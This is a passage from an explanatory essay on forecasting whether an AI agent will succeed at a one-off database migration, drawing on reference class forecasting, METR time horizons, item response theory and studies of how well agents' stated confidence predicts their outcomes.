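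The study also cannot establish that believing a project is unique causes overruns. Leaders rated their projects after the work was over, and a leader whose budget had doubled may have been more willing to call the project unique. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out statistically, but they favour the view that the bias leads to overruns, partly because projects with complex processing, shifting requirements and many unknowns in the design also received higher ratings. But difficulty could make a project both seem unique and cost more, without the belief itself adding to the cost. In the researchers' main regression, these features explained no extreme overruns beyond what the uniqueness rating explained, though in another model the unknowns had a small effect of their own. Collecting the ratings before work starts and then following the projects would be a better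 test.

If leaders who call their projects unique go on to have larger overruns, the company should allow for a larger overrun when its own project leader makes that claim, whether the leader is biased or has correctly noticed that the job is hard. Why the two are linked matters less for forecasting the overrun than for finding a remedy.

### Choosing and combining classes

Kahneman and Tversky already saw that a larger reference class tends to be less relevant to the new case. An author's other books are the natural comparison for a new one, but there may be so few that its sales fall outside their range. Hardcover novels as a whole are numerous but too varied to be a close match. Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues (2025), in *The C-BA method*, list problems that other researchers have met in practice. In one study of infrastructure, reference class forecasting became the worst way to set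 a contingency budget when the class wasn't specific enough. In another, experts chose the class using the same biased judgement that the method was meant to bypass.

Combining a small class with a large one reduces the error that comes from having few cases. The billing company could add 20 hypothetical cases to each class, 16 of them successes, to match the 80% rate for all migrations. The rate for old systems then becomes (33 + 16)/(60 + 20), or 61%, and the rate for the company's own projects becomes (9 + 16)/(10 + 20), or 83%. The rate based on ten projects moves two-thirds of the way towards 80%, while the rate based on sixty migrations moves only a quarter of the way. The company has to choose the figure of 20 by judging how much the classes have in common. The two rates still differ by 22 points, but if the company would make the same decision at 61% as at 83%, it doesn't have to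 settle which is right. It could use either as a starting probability and revise it in light of later evidence.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also recommend *similarity-based forecasting*, which gives more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one. Suppose three earlier migrations took 10%, 40% and 100% longer than planned, and an engineer rates their similarity to the billing job at 2, 3 and 5. The weighted forecast is (2 × 10 + 3 × 40 + 5 × 100)/10, or a 64% overrun. If a colleague rates them 5, 3 and 2 instead, the forecast falls to 37%. The ratings are still judgements, but the two engineers can see exactly where they disagree and argue about it. Even a rough comparison can expose an unrealistic plan. McKinsey Quarterly describes an exercise in which a group of investors forecast a return of about 50% on one investment, then found that this was more than double the average for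 the most similar ones.

Earlier projects that are a poor match for a new one can still set a limit on its estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount how a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear plants, which hardly anyone had done before. Consultants had given the official a lower risk of overrun than the recorded risk for ordinary roads and railways. That made no sense for a longer and less familiar job, so the official used the transport figures as a minimum. By the same reasoning, if 80% of all migrations succeed, anyone who gives the migration of a twenty-year-old database with undocumented rules a 95% chance of success would need to justify the higher figure.

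Different parts of a project can also have different reference classes. A bank's project leader told Flyvbjerg and colleagues that large programmes seemed unique until the bank broke them down into tasks. The leader said that someone else had always done tasks such as planning a cut-over or setting up a test environment. The billing company can find earlier examples of exporting files and loading records, but not of finding the discount.

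Failures that are missing from the record are harder to correct for. If Kahneman's team had looked only at finished textbooks, they would have learned to expect seven to ten years of work, but not that 40% of teams gave up. Flyvbjerg's roads and the 219 IT projects were all complete, too. Organisations that keep good records and share them are also probably better managed than most, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues say of their own sample. To get a base rate for success, a company has to count all the projects that people started, including those they abandoned.

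Some critics object to the explanation behind the method. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, describes a long dispute over whether overruns come from biased estimates or from complexity and honest error. Past overruns include the effects of both, so the method can work whichever side is right, provided that the causes persist. That is doubtful for the billing company, because people carried out most of the migrations on record. An agent won't resign halfway through, but it may make mistakes that no database engineer would make. The old records don't show the net effect of these differences, which is a reason to look at agents' results on other tasks as well.

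### Tests of the method

In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Most later tests apply the method to finished projects to measure how accurate its forecasts would have been. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, found that the method predicted cost and time better than two standard techniques. One simulates the project many times with random variations, and the other extrapolates from progress so far. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, this comparison used a single construction project, with four reference classes ranging from construction in general to office finishing.

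Cantarelli and colleagues also describe a larger test on 420 building projects in Turkey, where the method improved cost forecasts. A related study found that it was the most accurate method early in a project, but that statistical models did better once the design was complete. A researcher saw no clear reason to adopt it for transport projects in Iceland, possibly because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

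Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, objects that such retrospective tests leave out the pressures on people still seeking approval for a project. Park instead compared forecasts that governments had actually used for 107 major projects. After Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003, its average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. British projects stayed within budget more often than their planners had aimed for, by 12%, while American projects, whose planners didn't use the method, fell short of their planners' target by 17%.

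This is the most direct evidence that the method improves real forecasts, but it has weaknesses. The 38% comes from an earlier Treasury review, because the original records no longer existed, and Britain and the United States differ in more than their forecasting methods. A larger budget also reduces the overrun even if the project costs as much as before, so a smaller overrun can reflect a better forecast without anyone having built anything better or more cheaply. The larger budget may even raise costs, since people tend to spend the reserves they have. Park also mentions the risk that planners who expect an uplift will submit lower estimates to begin with.

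All of these tests concern buildings and transport, and they measure money or time. The billing company mostly wants to know whether its invoices will be right, and project records rarely contain that kind of result. The sample of 219 IT projects came from organisations that Flyvbjerg and colleagues had selected for their record-keeping, but only about one in six of the projects had usable data on whether they delivered their expected benefits.

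## Predicting an agent's success on a task it has not seen

Records of human projects show how often migrations go wrong, but not how well an agent would do on one. There are also records of how agents did on thousands of other tasks, but the billing company has never needed any of those done. To use the agent records, the company needs a measure for comparing its migration with those tasks. One candidate is how long a person would take to do each task.

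### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, gives agents tasks that it has also given to people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most are tasks in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock, then takes an average of the successful times (the geometric mean). For each agent it fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

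P(success) = sigmoid(β(log h − log t))

Here sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the agent's *50% time horizon*. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can keep going. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

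The task length at which the curve gives some other probability p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. That ratio implies a β of about 0.86. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the curve would then give these lengths:

| Chance of success | Time a person would need |
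|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 95% | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 12 minutes |

The bottom row is an extrapolation that METR doesn't make. To measure 99% horizons, METR estimates it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is close to the 299 failure-free trials needed to demonstrate 99% reliability. Scoring errors would also have to be far rarer than 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR also warns against treating a horizon as the length of task that can safely be delegated, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

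### What 50% means for a single task

An agent that succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the others. METR found a mixture for GPT-5, a 2025 model whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied between runs on the rest.

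Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency in METR's public data on 26 models. They grouped repeated runs by model and task. If the chance of success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human, about 60% of these groups should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

So the 50% mostly reflects uncertainty about which kind of task this is, which makes a trial on the task itself very informative. Suppose the company's migration is equally likely to belong to any of GPT-5's three groups, and that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks in the variable group. Before any trial, the chance of success is 1/3 + 1/6, or 50%. After one success it rises to 83%, and after one failure it drops to 17%. This assumes that the company can recognize a success.

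### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. METR later warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

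*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update, published on November 20. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from the news site The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (presumably at a 50% success rate), and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and the January 2026 version found 131 days for models since 2023.

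At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. So a year-old record of what AI agents in general can do is of little use to the billing company, which needs results for the model it will run.

The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR had them design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links such weaknesses to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

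The billing migration involves both kinds of work. The new database rejects a malformed date within a second, but if the agent drops the forgotten discount, the first sign may be an angry customer three weeks later. A time horizon measured on automatically scored tasks is therefore much better evidence of how well the agent will handle the dates than of how well it will handle the discount.

Other evidence also suggests that horizons are shorter on tasks unlike those tested. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. It also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI in their own research. The 80% horizon was 33 times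 shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than benchmark results implied for the same models. These multiples are uncertain because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI capability, and because real work includes some requests that nobody could fulfil. But converting that index into horizons is unlikely to explain such a large gap by itself.

### How uncertain the curve is

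Nguyen and Fithian also questioned the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They estimated the curve's shape from the data and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's, mainly for models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two curves nearly coincide.

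Their warning about task length is more relevant to a large one-off task. The tasks they analysed stop at about 30 hours, and they see no prior reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to stay the same for longer tasks. They also note that human time predicted success poorly when other researchers tested it on video understanding and on a broad range of paid work.

Individual horizons are imprecise even for software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR enlarged its task suite, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to about 7 when METR excluded the tasks it had made public. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time barely changed in any version of that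 analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than an individual agent's horizon, which is what a company would need for its own forecast.

The company must also estimate t for its own job, and that estimate may be far off. About 80% of METR's estimates came within a factor of four of the true time. Suppose an engineer thinks the migration would take a person 40 hours, and the agent's horizon is also 40 hours. The forecast is then a 50% chance of success. If the true time is 10 hours, the forecast should have been 77%, and if it is 160 hours, 23%. The engineer should estimate the time for a contractor new to the company, not for a clerk who has used the old system for years, because METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge.

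It is also unclear what counts as one task. METR's tasks are coherent units that can't be trivially split, and it would call a thousand separate one-hour problems a one-hour task done a thousand times. If the migration is really ten separate jobs of four hours each, the same curve gives 88% for each job. If the jobs fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is only 28%. Two reasonable descriptions of the same work lead to different forecasts, as with the choice of a reference class.

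### Item response theory

Human time is a stand-in for difficulty. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, estimates difficulty from the results themselves. Its simplest version gives each agent one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty:

P(success) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

For two invented agents and three invented tasks, this gives:

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 4 |
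|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with ability 1 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Agent with ability 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |

The analyst has only the record of passes and failures, and looks for abilities and difficulties that would make that record probable. An agent that passes half of a hard set therefore gets a higher ability estimate than one that passes half of an easy set, and agents can be compared even if they didn't all attempt the same tasks. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the predicted chance of success, so the zero point is arbitrary. METR's curve is a special case in which ability is β log h and difficulty is β log t.

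Using a single number for difficulty assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent. This assumption fits poorly if one agent writes excellent SQL but rarely asks questions, while another writes poor SQL but asks questions often. The billing company faces a larger obstacle because no agent has attempted its migration, so someone would have to predict the difficulty from the task itself instead of estimating it from results.

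### Predicting difficulty before a run

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues tried this on four coding benchmarks in *Agent Psychometrics* (2026). They first estimated each task's difficulty from agents' actual results. Then they described each task using a language model's grades on 15 points, such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires, and an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed from the task's text. They fitted a linear formula to some tasks and used it to predict the difficulty of others from these descriptions. They also split an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the harness, which let them combine results from several leaderboards.

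They scored their predictions by AUROC, the chance that a successful attempt received a higher predicted probability of success than a failed one. As a baseline, they ignored the task and used only average success rates from earlier results. As an upper limit, they used task difficulties fitted to all the results, including those they were predicting.

| What was new | Benchmark | Baseline | Predicted difficulty | Upper limit |
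|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

The method closed about 30% to 55% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit when it could learn from other tasks in the same benchmark, and about 30% on a benchmark it had not seen. On the unseen benchmark, the language model's grades predicted slightly better without the embedding, but Ge and colleagues still call such predictions a coarse first estimate.

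Much of the predictor's success depended on having access to each task's reference solution and scoring tests, which a one-off task lacks. When Ge and colleagues gave the grading model only the problem statement, AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.774 to 0.710 on GSO. It hardly changed on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The billing company has a problem statement and a database but no reference solution, because producing one is the agent's job.

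The split between model and harness is more useful to the company. When a model and a harness had each appeared in the data but never together, AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.930, against a baseline of 0.852. A company that wants to pair a well-tested model with a well-tested harness can therefore predict fairly well how the pair will do on the benchmark's tasks, but not how it will do on the company's own task.

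### A high score without any knowledge of the task

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) explains how a method that uses no information about the individual task can score as high as the 0.718 baseline. Krsteski and Meyer collected results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, though not every agent attempted every task. When they gave every task the same difficulty, AUROC (AUC in the paper) was still 0.715.

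A smaller case shows why. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks, and the strong one solves seven while the weak one solves three. A predictor that treats all tasks alike gives each agent one probability of success for every task, higher for the strong agent. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 49 pairs the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks 9 pairs incorrectly because the weak agent succeeded and the strong one failed. The other 42 pairs are ties because both attempts are by the same agent, and each tie counts as half. AUROC is (49 + 21)/100, or 0.70.

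The predictor's scores reflect only which agent is better and nothing about the tasks. If the company has already chosen its agent, every task gets the same score, so every comparison is a tie and AUROC falls to 0.5. A published AUROC that mixes strong and weak agents can therefore greatly exaggerate how well a method would separate safe jobs from risky ones for a single agent. In the results of Ge and colleagues, only the gain over the baseline reflects knowledge of the tasks.

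Krsteski and Meyer instead checked whether their predictor could correctly rank tasks from the same benchmark by difficulty. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. For one input, they ran a smaller model on a language model's written reasoning about the task and recorded how uncertain its predictions of what came next were at each point. They combined this with other features, such as the length and structure of the task description.

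| Inputs | Similar tasks in the training data | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| One model's uncertainty | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

In a variant of the analysis, the full predictor put two tasks in the right order 68% of the time when it had seen similar tasks, and 60% of the time on a benchmark it had not seen. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 60% figure varied by about ten percentage points between benchmarks, so on some of them the predictions were probably no better than guessing.

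One of their examples resembles the problem of the forgotten discount. The predictor rated a programming task in SWE-bench Verified as about average in difficulty, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. OpenAI had flagged the task in an audit because its description left out necessary information. If that omission made the task hard, reading the description could not have revealed how hard it was. Krsteski and Meyer suggest using such gaps between predicted and actual difficulty to find faulty tasks, but that requires results from many runs.

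### A starting probability for the migration

The correction that Kahneman and Tversky proposed for book sales also works here. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of average difficulty, the predictor rates a new task one standard deviation easier than average, and a standard deviation is worth two units on the scale of item response theory. If the prediction were perfect, the chance of success would be sigmoid(2), or 88%. With a correlation of 0.399 between predicted and true difficulty, the task is probably only 0.4 standard deviations easier than average, and its true difficulty remains very uncertain. Averaging over that uncertainty gives a chance of success of about 63%. With the correlation of 0.225 that Krsteski and Meyer found on unseen benchmarks, the chance is about 57%.

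| What is known about the difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Exact difficulty | 88% |
| Prediction, with similar tasks on record | 63% |
| Prediction for an unseen benchmark | 57% |
| Nothing | 50% |

The billing migration is less like the tasks on record than the tasks behind the 57% were, because even an unseen benchmark has clear instructions and a scoring program. The migration's description therefore gives little reason to depart from the agent's average success rate. That average is also in doubt, because it comes from tasks whose authors had defined success in advance. A company that starts with an estimate of 50% on this basis should be ready to revise it quickly once it has evidence from the job itself.

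## What an agent's stated confidence is worth

The easiest evidence to get from the job itself is the agent's estimate of its chance of success. The billing company can ask for one before the weekend, on Saturday afternoon, and when the agent reports that it has finished. The weight these estimates deserve depends on how well similar estimates have matched the results of other tasks.

### Before, during and after the work

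Kaddour and colleagues compared all three moments. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming jobs that usually require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, so differences between the estimates came from what that agent could see, not from differences in ability.

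Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the task description and the existing code. After a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps, it read the record of the run so far. At the end, it examined the finished change. It could never run the tests that decided the score.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
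| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before (95% interval) | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after (95% interval) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

The average estimates were at least twice the actual success rates. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

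The agents' estimates also barely distinguished successes from failures. For every model, the estimate made before the work was slightly better at this than the one made afterwards, despite using less information. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the intervals range from guessing to moderate skill.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts an agent from what made the task hard. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, it put its chance of success at 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting in other software. After examining the finished code, it called the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

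Confidence usually fell during the work. GPT's average estimate went from 67% after a quarter of the steps to 47% after three quarters, and Claude's went from 58% to 17%. Confidence fell about as much on attempts that later succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop was not a useful warning. Claude's fell a little more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points), and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Only Gemini's AUROC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64. If the billing company had a Claude agent of this kind watch the migration and stopped the work whenever the estimate dropped sharply, it would interrupt good runs at least as often as bad ones.

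### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different prompt after the work was done. It told the agent to look for problems in the change before estimating the chance that it was correct, whereas the ordinary prompt only asked whether it was correct. One task was to make an online library catalogue return an extra identifier for each book, and the change failed. With the ordinary prompt, the agent saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. With the bug-seeking prompt, it followed the data further, noticed that later code would drop the new identifier, and gave 25%.

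The prompt reduced the average estimate to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The longer examination raised the average cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

When estimates are far too high, lowering all of them improves calibration even if the agent has learned nothing about the individual tasks. To check whether this had happened, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the prompt lowered estimates for successes and for failures.

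| | Drop on successes | Drop on failures | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, bug-seeking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt had almost the same effect as subtracting 12 points from every estimate. That brings the average closer to the truth but leaves the order of the tasks nearly unchanged, so discrimination can hardly improve. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failures than on successes, which moved the two groups apart, as would happen if these models found more real faults in the bad solutions. But the difference between the drops could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so the evidence for better discrimination is weak.

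Asking several models does not replace looking for faults. When asked before the work whether an attempt would succeed, the three models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-seeking prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. If three agents all tell the billing company that the migration will succeed, they may only be agreeing because all three are too optimistic. A specific objection is more useful because somebody can check it and, if it is correct, repair the fault.

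### Learning from failure

An agent might judge its chances of success more realistically if it could see its own failures. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They began with a simpler experiment, in which models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Overconfidence shrank as general ability rose among Claude models, but not among Llama or GPT models.

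To test learning, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned one dollar, a failure cost one dollar, and declining cost nothing. They chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model learned the result of each contract it accepted and could still see earlier contracts when considering the next one.

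Over 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. By accepting fewer contracts, Sonnet 3.5 made use of the modest ability it already had to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones. That ability, measured by AUROC, did not improve.

Every model still predicted success more than half the time after repeated failures. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were close to rational given their stated probabilities, so the poor decisions came mainly from inflated estimates. An agent that tells the billing company to go ahead may be reasoning correctly from a probability that is much too high. Showing it a list of earlier failures may make it more cautious, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to notice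 which databases are dangerous.

Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models through 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, asking for a new confidence estimate after every use of a tool. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly grew on the tasks they would fail. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

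In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Claude's confidence fell during the work. A separate agent read the record, with instructions that mentioned signs of confusion, whereas in Barkan and colleagues' experiment the model doing the work rated itself. The models and tasks differed too. Whether confidence rises or falls during a run may therefore depend on the set-up, and the company shouldn't treat either change as informative without testing its own set-up.

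### Early estimates and changes of course

An early estimate also loses its value if the agent later abandons the approach the estimate applied to. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this on three benchmarks of difficult questions that agents answer by searching the web. Five models attempted each question eight times and stated their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, AUROC averaged 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the probabilities of the model's words exceeded 0.60, and after 90% of the steps all were still below 0.70.

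One question was to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose pupils had won Nobel Prizes. It found the answer, Francis Bartels, only when it combined the clues. Its confidence was 70% on the first search, 55% on the search that led to Bartels and 95% at the end. The 70% was a judgement about an approach that the agent soon gave up.

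On the English web-browsing benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one clear change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run. Li and colleagues counted these changes by searching for phrases such as "try a different approach". In a manual check, this search missed about a quarter of them. Before the last change in a run, confidence barely correlated with whether the final answer was right (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the later steps were also closer to the end of the run, when the agent had more information.

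Confidence was more informative during command-line tasks, where a command can change files that later steps depend on. Agents changed course less often in these tasks, and three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. The billing migration is similar because an agent can't easily abandon a half-filled database. Its Saturday estimate might therefore be more informative than one made halfway through a web search. But Kaddour and colleagues and Barkan and colleagues used programming tasks that also involved changes to files, and confidence during those runs was often a poor guide to the outcome.

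Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One made the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80% during a run. The other let the agent finish, then restarted it if its final confidence was below 90% and told it that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models they tested.

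A web search can start again because it leaves the websites unchanged. The billing company could follow the same rule on a copy of its database, but not after the new system has sent invoices. Among finished runs, 88% of those with confidence below 90% had failed, but the rule would have missed about a quarter of all failures because their confidence was higher.

### How much a forecast should change

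Li and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run, far better than the 0.51 to 0.58 in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The choice of model can't fully explain such differences. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, asked Qwen3.5-27B for its confidence on simulated customer-service tasks and found an AUROC of 0.485 for an airline and 0.523 for a shop. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the same model scored 0.80 to 0.92 on the three sets of web questions and 0.85 on command-line tasks.

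The teams may have asked for confidence in different ways, but the kind of task probably matters too. An agent looking for a headmaster can compare a candidate with every clue in the question, and an agent on a command line can see whether its program runs. A customer-service agent may get no sign that it has misapplied a company's refund policy. Kaddour and colleagues' estimating agents couldn't run the code they were judging. In the billing migration, an agent would probably be a better judge of whether the files loaded than of whether it had found every pricing rule.

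The table translates AUROCs into changes in the forecast. Suppose the billing company's forecast starts at 50%, and confidence scores for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows the forecast after the agent reports a confidence one standard deviation above or below the midpoint between the two curves' averages.

| AUROC | Forecast after high confidence | Forecast after low confidence |
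|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.58 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.64 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.85 | 81% | 19% |

An unusually confident report should raise the forecast by only seven points if the AUROC is 0.58, but by about 30 points if it is 0.85. Whether a report is unusually confident depends on the agent's usual stated confidence. A stated 80% means little from an agent that averages 73%, and it would have been a sign of unusual doubt from Gemini, whose stated confidence before the work averaged 99%.

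The company also needs to check what a published AUROC reflects. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) took the geometric mean of an agent's confidence scores over all the steps in each run of a simulated household task, and found AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96. When he replaced the agents' scores with random numbers, the AUROCs were still 0.92 to 0.94. The geometric mean tended to be lower for longer runs, and failed runs were longer, so the AUROCs mostly reflected run length, which the company can measure without asking the agent how confident it is.

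More elaborate measures have brought modest gains so far. Ma and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the whole record of a run, linking steps that depend on each other or repeat the same action. For Qwen3.5-27B, their method's AUROC averaged 0.656 over three benchmarks, compared with 0.608 for the best earlier method. By the calculation above, this improvement means an unusually good report would raise a forecast of 50% to about 64% instead of 60%.

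### Recalibrating the numbers

If an agent is consistently too confident, an analyst can correct its numbers afterwards. A common method, *Platt scaling*, takes a set of past scores with known outcomes and fits the formula

corrected probability = sigmoid(a × score + b)

The analyst chooses a and b so that the corrected probabilities match the outcomes as closely as possible. Kaddour and colleagues found that this reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary post-task estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug-seeking prompt had reduced it only to 0.30.

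As long as a is positive, the correction keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. With an AUROC of 0.58, most corrected estimates must lie fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%. They resemble the forecasts of Ann, who gave every migration the same well-calibrated number. These estimates are better than 73%, but most of the improvement comes from knowing the benchmark's success rate and very little from the agent's opinion.

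A correction can also fail when circumstances change. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested a small search agent on factual questions, first with an old copy of Wikipedia and then with a live web search. It answered 35% of the questions correctly with the old copy and 76% with the live search. Its confidence averaged well over 90% in both cases, so its calibration error fell from 0.61 to 0.21 without any change to the model. Subtracting 61 points from every confidence score would have been about right with the old copy and about 40 points too much with the live search.

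The billing company faces the same difficulty. It could measure how overconfident its agent is on a programming benchmark, but it would have to assume that the agent is equally overconfident about old billing databases.

### Training for better confidence

Unlike recalibration, which changes how we interpret an agent's stated confidence, training can change the confidence it states. Xuan and colleagues first studied how tools affect confidence, using a model with 3 billion parameters. They took questions the model got wrong both with and without tools, and compared its confidence without tools to its confidence after training to use them. Average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% to 95% on one set of questions with web search, but fell from 97% to 87% on competition mathematics with a program that runs Python code.

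Their explanation is that code often produces an error message when something is wrong, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. They count SQL among the tools that behave like code. That is encouraging for the parts of the migration where a mistake produces an error, but a query that ignores the forgotten discount will run without one.

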